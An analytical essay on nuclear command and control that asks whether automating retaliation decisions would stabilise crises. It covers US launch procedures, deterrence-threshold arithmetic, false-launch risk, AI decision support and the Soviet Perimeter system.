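# Whether removing human decisions from nuclear command makes crises more stable

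## Who decides in a nuclear crisis, and what makes a crisis stable

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its forces. Decision points are the steps where the process cannot continue until a person judges or approves something. In most nuclear states, one leader or a very small group makes the most important decision.

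That arrangement keeps officers and machines from starting a nuclear war on their own, but it also gives an adversary a target. The adversary can try to kill the person who holds a decision point, cut that person off from the forces, or rush, frighten or deceive them. A decision point open to such attack is a human bottleneck. A few strategists have argued that automating the decision to retaliate would make crises calmer, because there would be no person in the chain to kill or frighten. Most people who study nuclear weapons think this would be reckless. Judging either view requires knowing who does what between the first warning and the launch. We start with the United States because far more is public about its procedures than about any other country's.

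### From warning to launch in the United States

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Officials call this "sole authority", and the National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. The president can ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024).

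Two accounts describe the rest of the process in detail. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) covers the whole system, drawing partly on interviews with former officials. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for a Russian missile attack.

Within about a minute of a Russian launch, infrared sensors on American satellites pick up the heat of the rocket plumes. The data go at once to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. By minute four, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM have to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. Medium or high confidence triggers a call to the president and an emergency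 conference with whichever senior advisers the operators can reach. At around minute nine or ten, the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses.

Ground radars provide data only after that. Five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect missiles in mid-flight from roughly ten minutes after launch. They provide an independent check on the satellites because they detect radar echoes rather than heat, so whatever causes a false reading from an infrared sensor should not also cause one from a radar. Confirmation by both kinds of sensor adds confidence, but a launch order does not require it. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrive, and in Blair's timeline the first briefing comes before the radars have had time to confirm or rule out an attack.

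The president then has until about minute 17 to decide. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with a book of prepared strike options. The president can pick one of these, ask for something else if time allows, or do nothing. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The war room turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, launch time and unlock codes, and sends it directly to the crews. The crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles check the message against codes in their safes, enter the plan and turn their keys. Their missiles start leaving the silos at minute 22, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Russian warheads begin to land at about minute 27, and American submarines begin firing at about minute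 35.

The table marks what each person in this chain can do. The minutes are Blair's.

| Step | Minute | Who holds it | Can they start a launch? | Can they stop one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | 1 | Nobody; sensors and software | No | No |
| First assessment | 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM | No | In practice yes: if they report no confidence, nobody calls the president |
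| Conference and briefing | 4–10 | Head of STRATCOM, defence secretary, other advisers | No | No veto; they can question and dissuade |
| Radar confirmation | 10–15 | Warning teams again | No | Only by persuading the president that the warning is false |
| Decision | 10–17 | President | Yes | Yes, by giving no order |
| Authentication and transmission | 17–20 | Pentagon war room or an alternate | Not lawfully, though it holds the codes | It can reject a wrong code or refuse an illegal order |
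| Execution | from 20 | Missile and submarine crews | No, not without the codes in the order | One missile crew cannot; a submarine's officers can, for their own boat |

Five missile crews of two officers each watch over a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch all the missiles that an order selects by turning their keys. The launch fails only if at least four of the five crews refuse. The designers wanted to prevent one dead or disobedient crew from blocking a valid order, but this also means that one crew cannot stop a launch by refusing on grounds of conscience. On a submarine, by contrast, a launch reportedly needs four officers to act together.

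Experts disagree about how much senior officers could do to stop a presidential launch order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that officers would question an order that came out of the blue before obeying it, and service members have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. Blair (2018) doubted this safeguard in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. He argued that the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, so the head of STRATCOM receives it when they do, and a countermanding message would almost certainly come too late. This disagreement matters a good deal for a first strike in peacetime but less for retaliation, when everyone in the chain believes that warheads are on the way and has almost no time to ask questions.

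The war room is another kind of weak point because its staff have no authority to begin a war, yet they hold every code that a launch order needs. The alternate command posts hold these codes too. A crew that finds the codes correct assumes that the president sent them. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### How long the president has

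Missiles from Russian soil take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast take about half that, according to both Blair and the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, look at the options and choose.

Other estimates are lower. In the 2018 article, Blair wrote of six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last thirty seconds. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, leaves the president two or three minutes at best. All of these figures are estimates, made by subtracting from the flight time the minutes that detection, assessment and transmission are assumed to take. Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the launch procedures themselves at two minutes for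 land-based missiles and twelve for submarine ones, which leaves 28 or 18 minutes of a thirty-minute flight for everything else. In an attack from nearby submarines, the warheads could arrive after 15 minutes, while Blair's sequence needs 22 minutes to get the first Minuteman out of its silo.

The president does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land, although the discussion so far assumes that the president wants to. As Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, American submarines at sea would survive an attack, bombers can take off early, and current policy allows the president to "ride out" a strike and answer later. Responding with forces that survived an attack is called a second strike. In practice, however, planning and exercises have favored launching before the warheads land. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that military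 planners had built a process that pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair reported that exercises still put presidents under this kind of pressure, which insiders call jamming.

If the president waits, the silo-based missiles may not survive, and neither may the president. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that if the president dies before acting, it will be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. Submarines can wait for months, but someone must still be able to give them an order. Much of the pressure to decide quickly comes from fear of decapitation, an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating the leaders who would order it.

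### Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they concentrate the authority to use them in different ways. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) covers all nine. Russia's system is the most like that of the United States. Its published doctrine gives the decision to the president and allows a launch on reliable warning of a missile attack. However, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have communications briefcases like the president's, and outsiders disagree about whether the president could get an order through without help from at least one of them.

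In China, authority over nuclear weapons lies with the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi Jinping chairs, and very little about the procedure is public. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles and promised never to use them first, so its leaders had little need to decide within minutes. China still makes that promise, but it is also building early-warning satellites and radars and preparing part of its silo force to fire on warning. A force like that will put Chinese leaders under the same pressure as an American president to decide within minutes.

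The British prime minister does not face this deadline. Britain deploys all its warheads on submarines, one of which is always on patrol, so it has no silo-based missiles to launch before an attack destroys them. Because an attack could still kill the government, each submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe, for the commander to open if London has been destroyed. The time pressure on a leader thus depends heavily on what kind of force the country has built. With either kind of force, retaliation still requires someone to have survived or left instructions.

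### What makes a crisis stable

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation thinks it would gain by using nuclear weapons first. A crisis can be stable in this sense and still be hostile and dangerous.

A little arithmetic makes the idea more exact. Let F be the loss a leader expects from a nuclear war that the leader's own side starts, S the loss from one that the other side starts, and p the probability that the other side is about to attack. Peace costs nothing. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × S, and striking first has a loss of F. Striking first looks better when

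p > F / S

Suppose that S is 100 and F is 90, because the victim would retaliate with nearly everything. The leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an imminent attack before striking first made sense. If the leader comes to believe that a quick strike on the enemy's capital would halve the retaliation, F falls to 45 and the required certainty falls to 45 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation and will worry more, which raises p on both sides. Strategists call this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Real leaders do not reason from three numbers, and they usually have choices other than striking and waiting, but the model shows that a human bottleneck does damage by lowering F for whoever might exploit it.

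Nuclear weapons could be used deliberately, inadvertently or accidentally. Use is deliberate when a leader with authority understands the situation more or less correctly and chooses to fire. It is inadvertent when a leader gives the order based on a mistaken belief, for example that an attack is under way or that conventional strikes on a radar site are the start of a nuclear attack. It is accidental when a fault or error causes it without any authorised decision. Unauthorised use, by someone who has the means but not the right, is usually a separate category. Writers differ over the labels, and some call any launch on a false alarm accidental.

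Crisis stability mainly concerns deliberate nuclear use. It also affects inadvertent use, because frightened leaders misread things, but it has little bearing on accidents. A state could therefore remove every incentive to strike first and still raise the chance of a false launch, which is nuclear use set off by a mistaken warning, a fault or a deception when no attack has occurred. Automation can also turn what would have been inadvertent use into accidental use. A false alarm that persuades a president to fire leads to inadvertent use, but if the same alarm triggers a machine, the use is accidental and nobody has had a chance to doubt the alarm.

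### What "AI in nuclear command" can mean

People use the phrase "removing human decisions from nuclear command" for several quite different arrangements. In decision support, software sorts sensor data, estimates whether an object is a missile or drafts options, but people still make every decision they made before. An automated launch system, once switched on, can order nuclear use without a further human decision. The person who switches it on makes that choice in advance, without knowing what the circumstances will be. No state is known to run such a system, and the Soviet Perimeter system, the usual example, is generally thought to have kept a few officers in the chain.

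Under predelegation, a leader gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It is often confused with automation, but it involves no machine. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this extensively, according to Blair, and the United States rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War. Predelegation removes the need to wait for the president's decision while keeping human judgement, but it increases the number of people who can start a war.

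Official statements do not always make clear who decides. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that American officers at a 2025 symposium said humans must always be "in" or at least "on" the loop, and that a machine alone would never decide on nuclear use. A person in the loop has to approve before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. If an enemy kills that person, the launch goes ahead under the second arrangement but not the first.

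In late 2026 the United States was introducing decision support, much of it far removed from the president. Nuclear systems have used automation for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Most of the current modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, and Dumbacher expects machine learning to be used mainly in planning, combining intelligence and early warning. Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" to other military uses at the Pentagon, though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The maintenance data for the Air Force's old Minuteman missiles are in some 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface to them, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman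 III missiles could reach 80 years*.

In August, Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, discussed tools for decision support and quick wargaming and said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. His statement is consistent with declared American policy and a 2024 understanding with China.

Automation comes closest to the sequence above in early warning. Existing systems are semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) went further and asked companies for AI that would fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data on space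 and missile threats and show the result within five seconds, preferably two. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, does not mention nuclear forces, but it specifies alerts that can feed either a human analyst or an automated workflow, and direct machine-to-machine links to command systems.

A tool of this kind would take no authority away from the president, but it could shape nearly everything the president hears in those few minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* therefore questions how much a promise of human control guarantees. If the people at the decision points have to rely on a machine's assessment to keep up, it is unclear what their control consists of. Adversaries also have AI. In Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Correll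 worried that they would use it for cyber operations, convincing disinformation and faster targeting, leaving American leaders with less time and worse information.

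## Two different arguments for automation: no one to exploit, and better judgement

People who want to automate nuclear decisions tend to give two reasons, often together. The bottleneck argument is that an enemy can kill or frighten a president but gains nothing by threatening a computer. The trust argument is that computers are better than people at working out what is happening and what to do about it. The two arguments need different evidence. A long record of computer errors counts against the trust argument. It seems to count much less against the bottleneck argument, which only calls for a machine that no enemy can intimidate, but that impression is partly wrong.

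### The bottleneck argument

The bottleneck argument has four premises:

1. Retaliation depends on a few people, and an enemy can stop, delay or distort it by acting on them.
2. Potential enemies know this.
3. In a crisis, the knowledge tempts them to strike first, or to press demands that they would otherwise drop.
4. An automated launch system retaliates without those people, so an enemy gains nothing by acting on them.

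If all four are true, automating the decision removes a reason to attack and makes the crisis more stable, even if the machine is not clever.

The American launch sequence, in which nothing happens until one person gives the order, supports the claim that retaliation depends on very few people. The claim about temptation rests more on reasoning than on observed cases. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that if others believe a cleverly designed first strike could make American weapons unusable, they will have a powerful incentive to strike first and early. This account of incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how often leaders have felt them. The claim about automation holds only if the machine can survive the attack and the enemy knows that it exists and believes that it works.

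### Five ways to exploit a decision-maker

Killing, isolating, hurrying, intimidating and deceiving a decision-maker work differently, and automation does not deal with them equally well.

The plainest way to disable nuclear command is to kill the leaders. An attacker who destroys the capital in the first minutes may leave a large arsenal that nobody is authorized to use. Isolating a leader who is still alive has the same effect, and jamming, hacking or conventional bombing of radars and relay stations might be enough to do it. The United States worries about this a good deal, and in its 2018 nuclear policy review it threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its command or warning systems. A Carnegie Endowment analyst who examined the threat knew of no earlier explicit one like it and thought it unwelcome.

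Advocates of automation talk most about time pressure. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time for a decision to almost nothing, and cited a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They also listed, as one option for the United States, placing missiles near an adversary's borders so that its leaders would be just as short of time. A leader under this pressure may fail to decide before the warheads land, which helps the attacker, or may fire on poor evidence, which helps neither side.

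An enemy can intimidate even a leader who is alive, well informed and able to retaliate. If it destroys a country's missile silos, spares its cities and warns that the cities come next, retaliating would leave the country worse off than holding back. An enemy who expects this restraint may think the attack worth trying. The underlying problem, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe it in *Out of the Loop*, is that using nuclear weapons against a state that can hit back may be irrational, so others may doubt a threat to do it. A machine with no off switch would be a commitment, meaning that it would make the threat believable by removing the country's option to back down.

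An enemy can also deceive in two ways, by hiding a real attack to prevent a response or by faking one to provoke it. A witness told the UK Parliament that AI could be used to spoof, hack or "deepfake" early-warning systems into showing a nuclear strike under way, and that a third party or non-state group might be responsible. In 1959, the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns was already writing about mischief-makers who provoke a war between two other countries.

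| What the enemy does | Effect on a human decision | What automated launch would change |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | Nobody with authority is left to order retaliation | Removes the weakness, if the sensors, computers and links survive |
| Isolates | The leader gets no warning or cannot send an order | Makes the leader's links matter less, but the machine needs links of its own |
| Hurries | The leader decides too late, or too soon | Prevents lateness, but leaves people less time to catch an error |
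| Intimidates | The leader could retaliate and chooses not to | Removes the weakness, unless someone can still switch the system off |
| Deceives | The leader misses a real attack or believes in a false one | Makes sensors and software the target instead of a person |

The phrase "nobody to exploit" is therefore about right for killing and intimidation but quite misleading for deception. An enemy can still fool a machine, and there would then be no officer later in the process who might notice that the alarm was odd.

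### The trust argument

Answering a nuclear attack well means detecting it, assessing it and choosing a response, all within minutes. According to the trust argument, machines do at least some of this faster and more accurately than people do, particularly people who fear for their lives. Giving these tasks to machines would therefore make a crisis safer, because there would be fewer missed attacks, fewer false alarms and more time for whoever decides.

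Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence specialist, made this case in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), a public debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Mineiro argued that because a missile's flight time is more or less fixed, any time software saves in identifying missiles and working out their paths gives the president more time to think. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, the first assessment takes about three minutes, so even instant software at that step would give the president only about three more minutes.

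Mineiro accepted AI almost everywhere in NC3, except for automated authority to release nuclear weapons with no human even on the loop. If machines assess attacks better than people, it makes sense to give people the machines' assessments. Justifying automated launch this way also requires the machine's judgement to be so good that a human check would make the result worse, and hardly anyone defends that claim. Schwartz and Horowitz found that nearly all scholars, even the relative optimists about military AI, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use.

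Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, would not accept even an advisory role for the software. Scharre said that a system that gives the right answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time is fine for many purposes, but not for this one. The two disagree about how reliable the software is, and neither's argument depends on whether an enemy can kill the president.

### Either argument can hold without the other

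Suppose a bunker contains a seismometer, a radiation detector and a receiver for a coded radio signal from the capital. If the ground shakes, the radiation rises and the signal stops, the equipment orders every surviving missile to fire. It cannot tell a war from an accident with one of the country's own warheads while the transmitter is down. Almost any junior officer would judge better. Yet an enemy gains nothing by killing the president, because the order will go out anyway. The bottleneck argument, that automation leaves no one to exploit, therefore holds for this system even though the trust argument, that machines judge better than people, fails completely.

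Suppose software that has never been wrong about a missile launch can tell the president within seconds how many missiles are coming, their likely targets and when they will arrive. An enemy able to kill the president in the opening minutes still has almost as much reason to do so as before, because the president would not be alive to act on the assessment.

Published proposals tend to mix the two arguments. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system with two modes. The manual mode speeds up warning and shows the president the response he or she chose in calmer times, while the automatic mode fires without a further order. The argument from better judgement supports the manual mode. Only the automatic mode would still work if the president were dead, and evidence that software is good at spotting missiles is not enough to justify it.

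### What an attacker compares

A simple model shows where the bottleneck argument depends on trust in machines, although so far it has seemed to need none.

In a crisis, a potential attacker can strike or wait. If it strikes and nobody answers, it gains G. If the victim retaliates, it loses L. Let r be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation. The expected result of striking is then

(1 − r) × G − r × L

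Waiting has a cost too, because the other side might launch first, on purpose or by mistake. Let q be the chance of that and D the loss it would cause. The expected result of waiting is −q × D. The attacker prefers to strike when

(1 − r) × G − r × L > −q × D

Collecting the terms in r gives

r < (G + q × D) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. An attacker who thinks the probability of retaliation is above this threshold will wait. This is the same comparison as the earlier one between F and S, but with separate losses for starting a war that brings retaliation and starting one that doesn't.

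The numbers from here on are illustrative. Take G = 10, L = 100 and D = 100. If q, the chance of suffering an attack while waiting, is 1 per cent, the threshold is 11/110, or 0.10. The attacker strikes only if it thinks it has a better than 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. If q rises to 10 per cent, the threshold becomes 20/110, or about 0.18, and an 82 per cent chance of escaping retaliation is enough.

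In the model, a human bottleneck affects r, the chance of retaliation. Somebody with authority has to be alive and connected in time, that person has to choose to fire, and the weapons have to survive and work. Suppose an enemy with a good plan for decapitation puts these chances at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product, r, is about 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so the enemy strikes. If the person is replaced with a machine that the enemy believes will work 95 times in 100, r rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and striking looks terrible. This is the benefit claimed in the bottleneck argument. But automation doesn't make the weapons more likely to survive, and the machine can't retaliate if an attack destroys them.

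A machine that might fire by mistake raises q, which makes waiting more dangerous for the enemy and so raises the threshold that r must exceed to deter it. With r at 0.86 this hardly matters, since q would have to exceed 80 per cent before the enemy preferred to strike. It matters when automation is a weak deterrent and carries a serious risk of false launch. Suppose that automation lifts r from 0.12 to 0.16 but also lifts q from 1 to 10 per cent. Without automation, the enemy waits, because 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.10. With it, the enemy strikes even though retaliation is more likely, because 0.16 is below the new threshold of 0.18.

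This kind of reasoning goes back to the beginnings of nuclear strategy. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how sure Soviet leaders would have to be of an American attack before they preferred to strike first, and called that threshold their "critical risk". Ellsberg warned against judging a military measure by one effect alone, citing the plan to put medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would slightly increase the damage the Soviet Union could expect after attacking, which looked like a gain for deterrence. But they would also be easy to destroy on the ground and very useful in an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting and would need less certainty before striking. Judging an automated launch system only by how surely it retaliates could lead to the same mistake.

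Under the model, automation also seems to offer little to the United States, where it is discussed most. An enemy would have to reckon with US submarines at sea, and would need great confidence in a decapitation plan to put r anywhere near 0.10. If r is already 0.4, raising it to 0.86 does not change the decision. The extra margin still has some value, as Ellsberg pointed out, because estimates may be wrong and leaders are not always calculating. States with small arsenals and fragile communications are closer to the threshold. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* raises the concern that some of them cannot tolerate a force that fails when attacked, and may loosen their controls as a crisis develops.

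### When the total risk falls

A government that installs an automated launch system wants both to deter its enemy and to reduce the chance of nuclear war from any cause. False launches add directly to that chance, whatever the enemy thinks of them.

Suppose, again for illustration, that automation cuts the chance of a deliberate attack from 0.5 per cent per crisis to 0.2 per cent. It then lowers the total risk only if it raises the chance of a false launch by less than 0.3 percentage points, or three extra false launches per thousand crises. If it raises that chance by 0.5 points, war becomes more likely even though automation deters more than half of the deliberate attacks.

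The bottleneck argument also requires some trust in the machine, but only that it will almost never fire without an attack. Unlike the trust argument, it doesn't require the machine to judge better than a president or a general. The acceptable rate of mistaken launches depends on how many deliberate attacks the machine prevents. If a deliberate attack was already unlikely, that rate must be very low.

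The limit of 0.3 points treats every war as equally bad, which may favour automation too much. An unanswered attack could instead count as one unit of harm, and an attack followed by retaliation as two, because it ruins a second country. If half of the deliberate attacks on the human-run system would have gone unanswered, the expected harm from deliberate attack is 0.5 per cent × 1.5, or 0.75 hundredths of a unit. With automation, nearly every attack meets retaliation, so the figure is 0.2 per cent × 2, or 0.40 hundredths. A false launch would presumably also bring a reply and cause two units of harm. Dividing the reduction of 0.35 hundredths by two gives the new limit: automation could raise the risk of a false launch by only 0.175 points before it increased total expected harm. The limit would still be 0.3 points for a government that counted only its own dead.

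The risk also depends heavily on how long the system stays on. Suppose there is one serious crisis every ten years, it lasts two weeks, and no attack comes out of the blue. If the machine runs all the time, the whole allowance of 0.3 points has to cover ten years, so the chance of a false launch must stay below about one in 1.2 million per day. If it runs only during the crisis, the limit is about one in 4,700 per day. Switching it on only for a crisis therefore lowers the risk of a false launch, but it partly restores the human bottleneck, because someone has to decide to switch it on. An enemy who expects that decision has a reason to attack before it is made, or to kill the person who would make it.

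The other side may also react by making its own forces quicker to fire. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) found that mutual fear does not escalate if both sides calculate and know the basic odds; either at least one side already has enough reason to attack, or neither does.

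The result changes once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss an attack by mistaking a bomber for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by mistaking a seagull for a bomber. With a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A side that feels more threatened will usually accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. That makes it more dangerous to its opponent, who then has a reason to do the same. Both can end up worse off than if they had held back. In Schelling's symmetrical case, where each side is equally likely to attack on purpose and both must have identical systems, the best bargain for both is to have no warning system. Schelling saw little hope of enforcing even a milder agreement, because an inspector can examine the radars but not the rules for interpreting them. With automated launch, those rules would be in software, which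 each side would have strong reasons to keep secret.

The x in the break-even calculation must therefore include the opponent's extra false launches. If one side's automation adds 0.2 points of risk and the other side's nervous response adds 0.15, the total of 0.35 points eliminates the benefit.

Nobody knows the true values of any of these numbers. A 2016 RAND report observed that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that a failure rate for deterrence of one in 100 million per year would be tolerable, while at 1 per cent per year a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. Hellman thinks that even a crude estimate helps when the range is that wide. A crude break-even calculation helps too, although it cannot settle whether a government should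 automate. An advocate of automation ought to be able to estimate how many deliberate attacks it would prevent and how many false launches it would add, and defend both estimates.

### Always and never

Feaver calls the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". A state wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. In the model, "always" corresponds to a high r, and "never" to keeping false launches out of q.

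Measures that help with one requirement often hurt the other. Permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters a code, make theft and unauthorised use much harder, but they also add one more thing that has to work when a launch is ordered. Predelegation helps with "always" and hurts "never". Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger stability if, early in a crisis, they give lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons.

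Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, used a reliability model to compare four American launch policies, ranging from waiting until warheads had landed to firing on warning. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond because the command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of the forces. A government could use their method to see how much more of one risk it would accept to reduce the other by changing policy. Automated launch could be assessed in the same way.

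Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* adds firm civilian control as a requirement, which makes the dilemma a trilemma. Its analysis of predelegation also applies fairly well to machines. A commander expected to retaliate after losing all contact with the president must already hold everything needed for a valid order, as the Pentagon war room does, and could therefore pass off an unauthorised order as genuine. An automated launch system would need the same codes and access, so anyone who gained control of it, from outside or inside, could send orders that the crews could not tell from real ones.

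Designers can make a machine more cautious, but it is then more likely to miss a real attack. Lowther and McGiffin propose that several different algorithms must agree before an assessment goes forward, with a person stepping in if they disagree. This should reduce false launches. But three independent detectors that each catch 95 per cent of attacks will all agree on only about 86 per cent of them. In the remaining cases the system waits for a person, who may be dead. An enemy could exploit this by killing the president and confusing just one detector.

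Feaver told the senators that a launch system with no human element had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought the idea "foolhardy in the extreme". Feaver thinks people add risks but also provide a chance to catch mistakes, so the best reforms give them more time. That view concerns "never", the requirement that weapons never be used by accident or without authorisation, whereas the bottleneck argument is mostly about "always", the requirement that they always work when ordered. Feaver considers both important, and warned that a reform that gave people more time but left the weapons unusable in a crisis could make war more likely.

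Some measures raise the chance of retaliation without adding much to the risk of a false launch. Schelling proposed protecting the weapons. If each side is confident that both sides' forces will survive an attack, neither is strongly tempted to strike first, and neither has to react in a hurry to what may be a false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, written in 1960, Schelling's aim is a force that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. Ellsberg recommended submarines, mobile missiles and hardened shelters for much the same reason. The weak point of these alternatives is that somebody still has to give the order to fire, but any case for automated launch has to beat them as well as the present system.

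## Retaliation when leaders are dead or cut off

The case for automation is strongest when an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, because nobody then has to show that a machine would judge better than they would. The Soviet Union feared such an attack, and in 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, so that it could still launch its missiles. Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter left the decision to launch to a few officers in a bunker. People often cite it as a case of a government handing retaliation to a machine, but the evidence for that is weak.

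### How Perimeter works

Perimeter can only be understood as part of the wider Soviet launch procedure. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself launch any missiles. After an alarm, the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from their briefcases.

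The General Staff then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would order a launch only after that, and they could still decide against it, for example if a single missile had landed and looked like an accident.

Perimeter covered the possibility that the leaders died during the wait. Work on it began in 1974, and engineers test-launched its rockets seven times between 1979 and 1986. Podvig's account and that of Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, together give this sequence:

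1. The leaders switch the system on, in a crisis or after an alarm. This gives a reserve command post conditional authority to launch.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions: tremors, flashes of light, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors register explosions, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone alive can give the order.
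4. If the links are dead, launch authority goes straight to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers launch command missiles, which carry radio transmitters. These fly across the country and broadcast the launch order directly to the silos.

Perimeter's command missiles can transmit a launch order to isolated forces even after an attacker has cut the cables and destroyed the relay stations. They only relay the order. The United States had similar rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and nobody called them a doomsday machine. Some of the confusion about Perimeter comes from the mistaken belief that its command missiles also issue the order.

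The main protection against a false launch is the requirement that sensors detect explosions first. A faulty satellite can give a false warning of missiles, but it can't shake the ground or raise the radiation level. The remaining danger is a real explosion that is not an attack. If a Soviet warhead had detonated by accident near Moscow, it might have set off the sensors and cut the communication links to leaders at the same time.

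### Whether an officer makes the last decision

In the early 1990s, former Soviet officials gave American researchers conflicting accounts of whether sensors could trigger a retaliatory launch automatically. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch everything automatically once someone had switched it on and the sensors had registered an attack. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser, also said that people had to activate the system but sensors would trigger it, and that it was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. Andrian Danilevich, a senior adviser at the General Staff, said the Soviet side had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.

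*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), includes an interview with Viktor Surikov. He said that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, which would fire the command missiles if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized".

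Korobushin is reported both to have told the Americans about the automatic system and to have had it stopped. He may have been describing a design rather than working equipment. The interviews can't settle this, because the men were recalling secret work from years before, and Hines wrote up Surikov's interview from notes.

An internal paper from 1985 is better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Podvig (2006) published the paper in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Perimeter had entered service that January, and Belyakov would have had no reason to complain if it had already been fully automatic. His complaint also fits Surikov's account, in which the automatic trigger had supporters in the party's arms-industry offices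 and opponents in the military.

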